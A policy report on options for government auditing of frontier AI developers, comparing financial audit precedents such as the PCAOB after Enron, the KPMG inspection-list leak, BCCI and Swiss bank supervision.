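# Auditing frontier AI developers for the government: design options and precedents from finance and other industries

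## What it means to audit a company for the government

An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified outside party, of whether a company's claims are true or whether the company meets a standard. In accounting, for example, audit firms check the books of listed companies so that investors don't have to take the managers' word for them. Governments also rely on people who are not civil servants to examine firms in detail in banking, nuclear power, aviation and pollution control, and some or all of the findings go to a public authority. Researchers and lawmakers now want something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An auditor would inspect a developer's safety practices in confidence and report to the government, while the public would see a summary or nothing.

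A frontier developer's staff learn, often before anyone else, whether a model can help a novice write malicious code or work towards a biological weapon, and how often the safeguards against such use fail. Customers, insurers and governments need that knowledge, but a developer cannot publish all of it, because training methods are trade secrets and a precise account of how a safeguard fails would help people get past it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private auditors under public oversight, point out that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company also has a conflict of interest, because the executives who decide whether a model is too risky to release are racing competitors to release it. Outsiders can therefore trust the company, go without the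 knowledge, or send in an auditor whom both sides trust to inspect the company and keep the details confidential.

This became urgent in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators (bodies that test models or review a developer's risk analysis) had the same access to a model as any customer, and the few with more access had negotiated its terms privately with each developer. Over the following months, models grew more capable, and several of the year's safety incidents began inside the companies during training and testing, where customers could not have noticed them. Lawmakers took up audit rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

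### How a financial audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, which are a set of claims about what the company earned, owes and owns. The managers remain responsible for those claims, while the outside audit firm's job is to gather enough evidence to state whether the accounts as a whole are fair. In the United States, the rules for this work come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

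Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the standard on auditors' general duties, an auditor must be independent in fact and in appearance, so a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would also have to consider the auditor impartial. The auditor may not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest, must weigh evidence that contradicts their claims as well as evidence that supports them, and may not settle for evidence that is "less than persuasive". For example, an auditor checking how much cash a company holds would ask the bank as well as the company's treasurer.

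Auditors don't check everything, and they don't need to, because what matters is whether an error is material. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. A hidden loan may well meet that test, but a lost taxi receipt at any large company would not.

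An audit ends with the auditor's opinion, which is "unqualified" if the evidence suffices and the accounts are fair. If something is wrong, the auditor gives a different opinion and explains why. If the auditor cannot obtain enough evidence to judge, PCAOB standards require a disclaimer (a statement that the auditor has no opinion) or withdrawal from the job. A company therefore cannot get an unqualified opinion by keeping the auditor out. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors likewise to count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer.

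A clean opinion gives readers "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB describes as a high level of assurance but not an absolute one. (Accountants also do lighter checks that give only "limited" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for AI.) The public tends to take a clean opinion as a guarantee that nobody has committed fraud, a misunderstanding that accountants call the "expectations gap". In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), the chief accountant's office at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, criticized auditors who begin by describing the limits of their responsibility, when their duty is to seek reasonable assurance against material misstatement from both error and fraud. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Readers of an AI audit would need to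 know whether the auditor had looked for deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes.

The comparison with finance is weakest on the criteria auditors apply. An accountant can judge whether accounts are fair because detailed accounting rules define fairness. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria of comparable detail. A developer could therefore make claims with so little content that checking them is pointless, such as their example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system". For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure a developer against the law and good industry practice as well as its own safety framework, the written policy that sets out which model capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. The field also has no settled definition of materiality, so there is no agreement on how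 big a change to a model should void a month-old audit.

### Results and the controls behind them

A company can publish correct accounts by luck. If one clerk both approves payments and records them, this year's figures may be right only because that clerk is honest, and next year the job might go to someone who isn't.

An auditor working under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) examines a company's internal controls as well as its accounts. These controls are the procedures and approvals that should keep error and fraud out of the accounts. The auditor looks for "material weaknesses", gaps that leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught. Such a weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement, and the auditor cannot call the controls effective if there is even one. The auditor works from the top down, assessing senior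 management's attitudes, how well the board understands and carries out its oversight role, and the safeguards against managers overriding the controls. The auditor spends the most effort where the risk is highest.

Brundage and colleagues compare an AI developer's system card, which describes a model's properties and risks, to a company's accounts, and the developer's safety and security measures to a company's internal controls. Suppose a system card states that a new model gives no useful help with nerve agents. An auditor of the result would rerun the tests or design new ones to check this. An auditor of the controls would ask who chose the tests, whether anyone repeats them after engineers update the model, who can waive a failed test, and whether the head of safety has ever stopped a launch. The audit of the controls could find serious problems even if the system card's statement is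 true.

The findings about controls are probably more useful to a government, since officials care about the next model at least as much as the current one. But they go out of date quickly. An auditor of financial controls gives an opinion as of a single date. AI developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

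### Who sees the report

The company makes the claims and holds the evidence. Its board of directors oversees the managers, so it is the first to receive the auditor's detailed findings, called the long-form report. The auditor is an intermediary between the company and everyone else. The government may write the rules, read the report, or act as a supervisor, which monitors named firms continuously, as bank regulators do. The public includes customers and investors, as well as people who never use the product but would be harmed if it caused a disaster. Audit regimes differ widely in how much of what the auditor learns is passed from one party to the next, but most follow one of three arrangements.

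When a listed company is audited, the auditor's opinion is public but the working papers are private. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors, requires them to document their work so that a reviewer can see what supported each significant conclusion. It can inspect those papers to check the auditor's work, but auditors write their opinions for investors.

When an audit report is confidential to the government, the authority receives the long-form report, including any weaknesses the auditor found, and the public learns at most that an audit took place. Officials can act on detail that no published opinion would contain, but citizens have to trust that they do. Whether the secrecy is worth this drawback is disputed.

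A confidential report with a public summary is meant to serve both readers, and Brundage and colleagues favour a version of it. The board, the relevant executives and, "in some cases", regulators would get the full text. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. Outsiders would get a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redaction. Unless a law or a contract entitles the government to the full report, this is a private audit whose full findings stay inside the company.

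### Inspection, testing and self-reporting

People often use "audit" for almost any way of finding out what a developer is doing. In a government inspection, officials use legal powers to examine the developer themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine oversight regimes, including aircraft certification, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity, to see when governments do this work and when they leave it to others. Public bodies were more involved where third parties could be badly harmed, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence themselves, and operators' internal auditors only help collect it. The paper concludes that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access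 to a model's inner workings, and that private auditors could review governance and security under public oversight. Even with this division of work, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

Brundage and colleagues would leave more to private auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with the technology, and that a government that did all the auditing would have too much power over AI. Neither position rests on strong evidence. Stein and colleagues described who audits what across industries but did not measure which regimes work best. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already evaluate models for developers and would be natural candidates to do these audits.

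Model testing is narrower than an audit. An evaluator gives a model tasks and measures what it does. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues report, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such tests are useful, and an auditor may well run some, but their results apply only to the version tested. An audit also covers whether customers get that same version, what else the developer runs internally, and who in the company read the results.

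*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes self-reporting, in which developers send safety information directly to government without an outside auditor. Details of training runs, resources and planned applications would go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. Evaluation results, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that report. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories can overlap, since a new technique for making a model behave as intended is both a capability and a safeguard. Self-reporting gives officials the developer's claims but doesn't establish that they are true. Under the proposal, a government that received a worrying report could request further evaluations and bring in independent auditors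 for them.

### Five questions to ask of any audit

1. Who appoints and pays the auditor? Under the auditee-pays model the company does both. An auditor whom the company selects has a reason to be lenient, as Stein and colleagues note, namely the hope of repeat business. A fee that does not depend on the result is only a partial cure, because the auditor may still suspect that future work, or future access, depends on pleasant findings.

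2. What does the auditor check? It may be a result or the controls behind it, a single model or the whole company. The yardstick may be a statute, or merely the company's own promises.

3. Who reads the findings, and in how much detail? A regulator who receives only the published opinion knows no more than a newspaper reader does.

4. Who checks the auditor? US finance has an oversight body for auditors in the PCAOB, which sets standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Confidential reporting makes the need greater, since outsiders cannot spot a sloppy audit that they never see.

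5. What follows a bad finding? Investors who read a critical opinion can sell their shares. Where only the government and the company read the report, investors and customers cannot react to it, so any consequence has to come from the company's own board or from officials with the legal power to order a change.

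## Financial audit in the United States after Enron

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress decided that investors needed someone other than a company's managers to vouch for its accounts. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold shares to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and let it require audited accounts from listed companies every year. Congress left this work to private accounting firms rather than government auditors, and each company chose and paid its own firm. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of accountants, told Senator Alben Barkley that accountants were audited by their own conscience.

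For almost seventy years, the accounting profession largely regulated itself. The SEC could discipline accountants, but the profession wrote the auditing standards and the firms reviewed one another's work. The Congressional Research Service (2002) described to Congress a system in which government agencies and professional bodies shared the job of regulating auditors. Enron's bankruptcy had just raised doubts about whether they did it well.

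Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, described the pressures on auditors to the Los Angeles Times (2002): "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that an auditor who went along with everything could end up in jail.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, which called the combination an "integrated audit".

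Some of Andersen's advice to Enron concerned the deals that brought the company down. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran private investment funds that traded with Enron and profited at its expense. These and other deals kept billions of dollars of activity off Enron's books and made the company look healthier than it was. In one group of deals, called the Raptors, Enron claimed to have protected itself against losses on its investments, but the protection depended on the value of Enron's own shares. Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's funds and a related partnership, on top of its audit fees. Andersen's auditors then had to judge accounting that their own firm had helped design.

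Andersen knew that the accounting was risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, briefed Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversaw its accounts, and handed out a page that rated every issue on it as high-risk in at least one respect. He wrote in his notes that Andersen was "on board with all of these, but many push limits". Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001, and it put Enron in the "maximum" risk category in its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000.

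On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's reliance on complicated deals to meet its targets, and decided to keep the client. They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). The next month, Andersen removed a partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request.

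Investors learned none of this, since Andersen kept giving Enron clean opinions. The directors heard more, though they and Andersen disagreed about how plainly Andersen had put it. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, told the subcommittee that he did not recall hearing that the accounting pushed limits, and that the auditors usually sounded comfortable with it. Jaedicke rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings, and none of the other committee members the subcommittee interviewed had ever done so about Enron. Andersen's private warnings to the board did little good, because the directors did not act on them and nobody outside the company had a right to read them.

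In October 2001 Andersen concluded that the accounting it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules, and Enron announced a $1.2 billion cut to its shareholders' equity. The SEC opened an inquiry within a day. Meanwhile, Andersen staff had been destroying Enron documents. The firm blamed Duncan and fired him. But according to the trade magazine CFO, Duncan told investigators that he too had received an email on 12 October reminding staff of Andersen's policy on disposing of documents.

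Prosecutors charged Andersen as a firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Andersen then gave up auditing listed companies, and its collapse put 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Only four large audit firms were left (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four), which has given regulators reason to avoid penalties that might destroy another. A government that relied on three or four qualified AI auditors would have the same problem.

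### What Congress changed in 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Most of the act's auditing rules address something that went wrong at Enron.

The Act made the audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disputes between the auditor and managers. Committee members must be directors, and they may not take consulting fees from the company. Enron had been paying one of its directors, Lord Wakeham, $6,000 a month as a consultant. The committee must also give employees a confidential way to report doubts about the accounts. Congress still had companies pay their own auditors, and changed only who inside the company chooses the auditor. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, later tested a more radical change.

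Congress also restricted consulting. While a firm audits a company, it may not keep that company's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, run its internal audit, or serve as its manager, lawyer or investment banker. It may sell other services, including tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. Under these rules Andersen could not have supplied Enron's "integrated audit".

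The Act requires the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to step aside after five years, to stop auditors and clients from growing too close. The previous limit for lead partners was seven years (EY, 2017). A firm also may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year. Congress considered making companies change audit firms too but only ordered a study, so a firm can keep the same client for decades if it changes the partners.

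The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. This makes it hard for them to claim later that they had not looked at the numbers. They must also state that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about every significant weakness in the company's controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls.

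Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over its financial reporting work, and requires the auditor to report on that assessment. Companies complained for years about the cost, and in 2010 Congress exempted smaller ones from the second requirement.

The last remedy was the PCAOB, which by EY's count ended more than a century of self-regulation. The board has five full-time members, of whom exactly two must be, or have been, certified accountants. As passed in 2002, the Act let the PCAOB fine a firm up to $15 million for intentional or repeated violations and bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a fee proportional to their market value, so it does not need an annual grant from Congress, and most of its money does not come from the firms it inspects. However, the SEC appoints its members,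 approves its rules and budget, and can reduce or cancel its penalties.

### What the PCAOB publishes and what it keeps secret

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, most by risk and a few at random. They read the working papers and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They also examine the firm's quality control, meaning the policies and procedures that are supposed to make all its audits sound. The firm can respond to a draft of the report, and the PCAOB includes the response in the final version.

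Part I of the report, which is public, describes faults in particular audits without naming the companies. The most serious faults go into Part I.A, which lists audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB cautions in its 2026 report on Deloitte that such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. For example, an auditor who never checked a stock count at a warehouse has done a bad audit even if the count was right.

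Part II of a PCAOB inspection report contains criticisms of the firm's quality control. According to the PCAOB's 2026 report on KPMG, it cannot publish these criticisms if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them, as it did for one firm in March 2026.

William McDonough, an early chairman of the PCAOB, called the rule "a wonderful discipline". Critics told the magazine CFO that it left audit clients unaware for up to a year of weaknesses in the firms they relied on. If the firm fixes the problem, the PCAOB never tells the clients about it. The case for the rule is that a firm can do most to prevent bad audits through quality control, and that it has more reason to fix a fault quickly if doing so spares it embarrassment. This incentive works only if publication would hurt the firm, and an AI auditor whose reports went only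 to officials would not face that threat. The officials would need another way to press it to fix its faults.

The Act also limits who can see the rest of the inspection material. Courts cannot obtain it for lawsuits, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The SEC and state accounting regulators receive more detailed inspection reports, and the SEC may see the underlying material. The PCAOB may also share that material with the US Attorney General, state prosecutors in criminal cases, and other federal financial regulators that regulate the audited company. All of them must keep it confidential.

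The audit firm itself is free to tell its clients' audit committees what inspectors found, as George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, points out in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He also argues that Congress could probably obtain inspection material for a public hearing, though no court has ruled on this.

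### The stolen inspection lists

An inspection tests a firm's ordinary work only if the firm doesn't know in advance which audits the inspectors will read. After poor inspection results, KPMG found out in advance which of its audits would be inspected.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Over the next two years Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, passed more lists to Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had already moved to KPMG. KPMG staff reviewed the audits chosen for inspection and improved the working papers before the inspectors arrived.

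The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner who had heard about the latest list reported it. The firm dismissed the staff involved. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for the scheme and for cheating by its auditors on internal training exams, including some on professional ethics.

The leak came from people moving between the inspector and the audit firm. Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year waiting period covers auditors who take top jobs with a client, but not inspectors who take jobs with an audit firm. AI auditing would probably be more vulnerable to such leaks, because few people have the skills and the developers pay very well. An AI developer that knew which tests an auditor planned could prepare its model for them, much as KPMG cleaned up its audit files.

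### Whether inspection improved audits

Researchers have had trouble measuring the effect of inspection because the PCAOB began inspecting nearly every large U.S. audit firm at about the same time. That left few uninspected firms for comparison.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. These auditors fall under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that shut inspectors out may also differ from the others in ways that affect audits,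 so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to inspection.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2017) compared changes over time at audit firms in the United States that inspectors had criticized more and less heavily. Firms whose inspection reports listed more faults in their audits of internal controls later failed more clients' controls. The increase included companies whose accounts turned out to be misstated, so the auditors were failing companies that deserved it, not just being cautious to avoid trouble. Audit fees also rose, presumably because the firms were doing more work.

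Both studies suggest that inspection makes auditors more willing to report bad news, at some cost to clients. Neither measures how much fraud inspection prevents.

Critics of financial auditing point out that auditors still miss most fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traces how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about one in ten, fewer than employees did. Many of these cases began before Sarbanes-Oxley, so they are weak evidence about audits today, but they show how poorly auditors did when they answered mainly to their own profession.

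Auditors reply that an audit offers only reasonable assurance, and that managers who conspire and forge documents can deceive a careful auditor. Counts of exposed frauds also leave out the frauds that audits deter and the errors that managers correct before the accounts are published. These points are fair, but they don't excuse Andersen, whose auditors knew about the important deals at Enron, had doubts about them, and approved the accounts anyway. Better detection methods would not have helped much there, because the auditor needed to be willing to refuse its client.

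### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed that provision, but the SEC, under new leadership, then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, cut its budget and made it shed a substantial number of staff, according to Kramer. The SEC could replace the members partly because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2010 that it could remove them without giving a reason, although Congress had originally required good cause.

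The reshaped PCAOB published its latest inspection reports on the six largest firms in August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
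| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It reports separately on audits of brokerage firms, and its inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors mostly choose the audits that look riskiest, so none of these figures is an estimate for audits in general.

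The Big Four may really have improved. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's rates have also swung before, falling slowly through the 2010s and then rising sharply in the early 2020s, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*.

Kramer doubts that better auditing explains all of the latest fall. He calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate in 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%, about twice what the PCAOB reported. He thinks chance is very unlikely to explain this, but his calculation does not rule out that inspectors changed which audits they picked. The PCAOB had dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day, but this time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May, PwC's three weeks later and EY's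 22 July. Kramer thinks this suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, the Big Four firm whose rate fell most, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, and there is some evidence that the regulator is not pulling back entirely. For example, the same chairman wants a permanent programme for inspecting brokerage auditors by early 2027. But outsiders cannot settle the question, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges to them confidential. Even if every finding had survived intact, the PCAOB might not be allowed to disclose that.

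Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Depending on how the government appointed and funded the body, a later administration could weaken it without repealing the law that created it.

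## Bank auditors who report to the supervisor: Switzerland and Britain

US auditors write their opinions for investors, but some bank auditors in Switzerland and Britain also send the supervisor reports that the public does not see. This arrangement is the closest working precedent for current proposals for frontier AI developers. In Switzerland, private firms regularly check whether banks follow the rules and report to the supervisor. In Britain, regulators order one-off reviews when a firm worries them. Britain also requires auditors to report serious problems without being asked, a duty introduced in response to the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1991.

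### BCCI and the Bank of England

At its height BCCI had more than 400 branches in 78 countries. It was based legally in Luxembourg, with head offices in Karachi and London, so no country's supervisor had a clear view of the whole group. The Bank of England, which then supervised banks in Britain, let the Luxembourg authorities take the lead for years. BCCI's auditor was Price Waterhouse, one of the world's largest accounting firms.

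Between January and April 1990, Price Waterhouse, which had begun to doubt BCCI's honesty, went to see Roger Barnes, the head of banking supervision at the Bank of England, about problems it had found while auditing BCCI's 1989 accounts. Barnes did little with the warning. Even after a second visit in March, he did not mention it to the Board of Banking Supervision, which gave the Bank of England outside advice, because he thought it wrong to trouble the board with mere suspicions. Lord Justice Bingham, who later investigated the affair, saw in this "a rooted unwillingness to believe ill of BCCI", according to the extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992). He wrote that a reputable auditor does not take such doubts to a regulator without fairly substantial grounds.

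The Bank of England later commissioned a formal investigation under section 41 of the Banking Act 1987 and gave the job to Price Waterhouse, which had approved the accounts of the bank under investigation. When a member of Parliament asked whether anyone had considered a different firm, the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, relayed the Bank of England's assurance that it chose whichever firm seemed best placed (Hansard, 1991). The Bank of England also promised to cover any costs and liabilities that Price Waterhouse incurred through the investigation, as was standard practice for section 41 reports (Hansard, 1992). This removed the fear of being sued as one reason for an investigator to soften its findings.

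Price Waterhouse's report on BCCI reached the Bank of England on 22 June 1991. It described what the government later called the largest fraud in banking history. On 5 July the Bank of England closed BCCI without giving its majority shareholders in Abu Dhabi any effective notice, although they had rescued BCCI the year before and put in more money that May.

Depositors had not known about the auditor's warnings. Even after the closure, Lamont refused to publish an earlier Price Waterhouse report on BCCI, from September 1990, because the Banking Act allowed disclosure only in exceptional circumstances, according to Hansard (1991). While BCCI was open, publishing a warning could have started a run on a bank that its owners were still trying to save. But secrecy meant that customers kept depositing money in a bank whose own auditor doubted its honesty, and that they depended entirely on the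 Bank of England to act.

### What the Bingham inquiry found

Bingham thought that closing BCCI was appropriate, but that the June 1991 report should not have come to the Bank of England as "the devastating surprise it did". He blamed the surprise partly on the Bank of England, which had not understood the messages it received, had not consistently passed them to its most senior people, and had not followed up the leads. He also thought that Price Waterhouse should have described the fraud more plainly and completely as it emerged, and should have pressed harder if it felt that nobody was listening. The firm had assumed that the Bank of England knew broadly what was happening. The majority shareholders had not disclosed everything they knew either.

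A leaked draft of Bingham's report was harsher about the timing. According to The Independent, it said that the key facts were established by 4 March 1991, four months before the closure, and that the Bank of England was negotiating a rescue with Abu Dhabi in the meantime. The final report accepted that the Bank of England had not grasped the scale of the fraud until June.

Bingham's most general criticism was that the Bank of England had come to rely too much on the auditors. Auditors had a crucial role in British supervision, he wrote, but the duty to supervise belonged to the Bank of England and "cannot be delegated". He also found that the Bank of England had greatly exaggerated the legal conditions for taking action. For example, it received mistaken legal advice when it considered whether to revoke BCCI's licence after BCCI pleaded guilty to money laundering in Florida in 1990. A better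 audit report would not have fixed this problem, since the Bank of England also needed lawyers who understood how it was allowed to respond to bad news about a bank.

Some politicians thought Bingham had been too lenient. In the House of Lords, Lord Peston objected to what he saw as an attempt to shift the burden onto Price Waterhouse, and complained that nobody at the Bank of England had resigned or lost their job (Hansard, 1992). The government accepted all of Bingham's recommendations. The Bank of England set up a special investigations unit and a legal unit, and strengthened its capacity to examine banks on site.

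The accounting profession's disciplinary scheme eventually fined Price Waterhouse £150,000 and ordered it to pay £825,000 in costs over its audits for 1987, 1988 and 1989, according to Accountancy Age's *BCCI*. The firm had given clean opinions on accounts that did not properly disclose BCCI's relationship with another group in the Cayman Islands. Price Waterhouse replied that BCCI had deceived it, and quoted Bingham's doubt that other auditors "would have acted very differently", as Accountancy Age reported. Bingham's remark supports the firm less than it appears to, because the government had not asked him to judge the auditors' work.

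### The auditor's duty to report

Before BCCI failed, British auditors had only professional guidance on when to go to the supervisor. Bingham recommended a legal duty, and the government extended the idea beyond banks to building societies, insurers and investment firms. According to Hansard (1993), the government published draft rules in March 1993 that would require a bank's auditor to tell the Bank of England anything the auditor believed relevant to whether the bank still met the conditions of its licence. Parliament debated the final versions in February 1994. The preamble to *The Accountants (Banking Act 1987) Regulations 1994* (1994) states that the Treasury acted because the profession had no satisfactory rules of its own on the matter.

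The duty now comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. An auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that the firm has broken, or may have broken, a regulatory requirement in a way that could matter to the regulator's decisions. It must also report serious doubts about whether the firm can stay in business or still qualifies for its licence. A bank cannot end the duty by dismissing its auditor, because the duty continues after the appointment ends, as ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reminds its members.

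The duty deals with an auditor who hesitates to speak, but Price Waterhouse had spoken, however imperfectly, and Barnes had not reacted. British law now also includes a rule meant to make supervisors listen. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, must plan to meet the auditors of certain firms at least once a year. In 2025/26 the rule covered 38 firms, and the PRA met the auditor of every one. These meetings give auditors a regular occasion to repeat a warning, though they don't guarantee that officials will take it seriously.

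An AI auditor would probably need a similar legal duty to report. Suppose it found in the second week of a three-month audit that a developer had switched off a safeguard. Without that duty, the auditor might be required by its contract to tell only the developer, and officials would not learn of the problem until the final report, if they received one.

### Switzerland's regulatory audit

Swiss banks undergo two audits. The financial audit is like the American one and ends in a published opinion on the accounts. The regulatory audit checks whether the bank obeys the rules that come with its licence, for example on capital, money laundering, risk management and the fitness of its managers. The auditor's report on this second audit goes to FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, and stays confidential. The same audit firm may do both audits, but it must report on them separately.

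The bank chooses and pays its audit firm. The firm and the person leading the audit need a licence from the Federal Audit Oversight Authority (FAOA), a public body that also inspects their work. Swiss rules bar the firm from some kinds of regulatory consulting for the bank it audits, which removes part of the conflict of interest that Andersen had at Enron.

The auditor then assesses the bank's risks and sends FINMA the assessment and an audit plan. FINMA's standard programme sets out which subjects auditors must cover, how often and how thoroughly, but FINMA can change the plan for a particular bank. For instance, it might ask for more work on money laundering at a bank with many foreign clients. Small banks with low risks can apply for less frequent audits.

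An auditor can examine a subject through a full audit or a "critical review". In a full audit, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the bank complies. In a critical review, the auditor does less work and states only whether it came across anything that suggests the bank does not comply. These correspond roughly to reasonable and limited assurance in ordinary accounting. FINMA needs to know which one the auditor did, because a report of no problems is much weaker evidence of compliance after a critical review than after a full audit.

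After the audit, the auditor sends its report to FINMA and makes it available to the bank's board. If the auditor finds a breach, it sets the bank a deadline to fix it and tells FINMA if the bank misses the deadline. It must report serious breaches to FINMA immediately. The auditor therefore handles part of the follow-up, leaving FINMA to deal with serious breaches and those the bank doesn't fix in time. This probably works well for something like a missing form, but less well for a problem that the bank and its auditor have got used to over many years.

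FINMA also inspects banks itself, especially the largest ones, and it can appoint its own investigator at the bank's expense.

### After Credit Suisse

In March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, to prevent its collapse. Credit Suisse had gone through years of scandals and losses, and its customers had been withdrawing money rapidly.

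Two official reviews followed, one by FINMA in 2023 and one by a parliamentary commission of inquiry in 2024. Both put most of the blame on Credit Suisse's leaders. FINMA's review described repeated interventions at the bank over several years and argued that the supervisor needed stronger powers. The commission was more critical of FINMA, which had granted Credit Suisse relief from capital requirements. Both accounts suggest that FINMA knew the bank was badly run but did not get its leaders to change course in time.

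Even so, the Swiss government decided that the regulatory audit needed improvement. In June 2025 it published the main points of a reform of the rules for banks that are too big to fail, which include "far-reaching measures" on regulatory audit, according to FAOA (2026).

The most contested idea is to have FINMA appoint the auditors directly. The International Monetary Fund has recommended this for years, to reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a bank pays its own auditor. FINMA's existing power to send in its own investigator shows that direct appointment is legally possible, but that power is for particular cases, and the investigator does not replace the bank's regular auditor.

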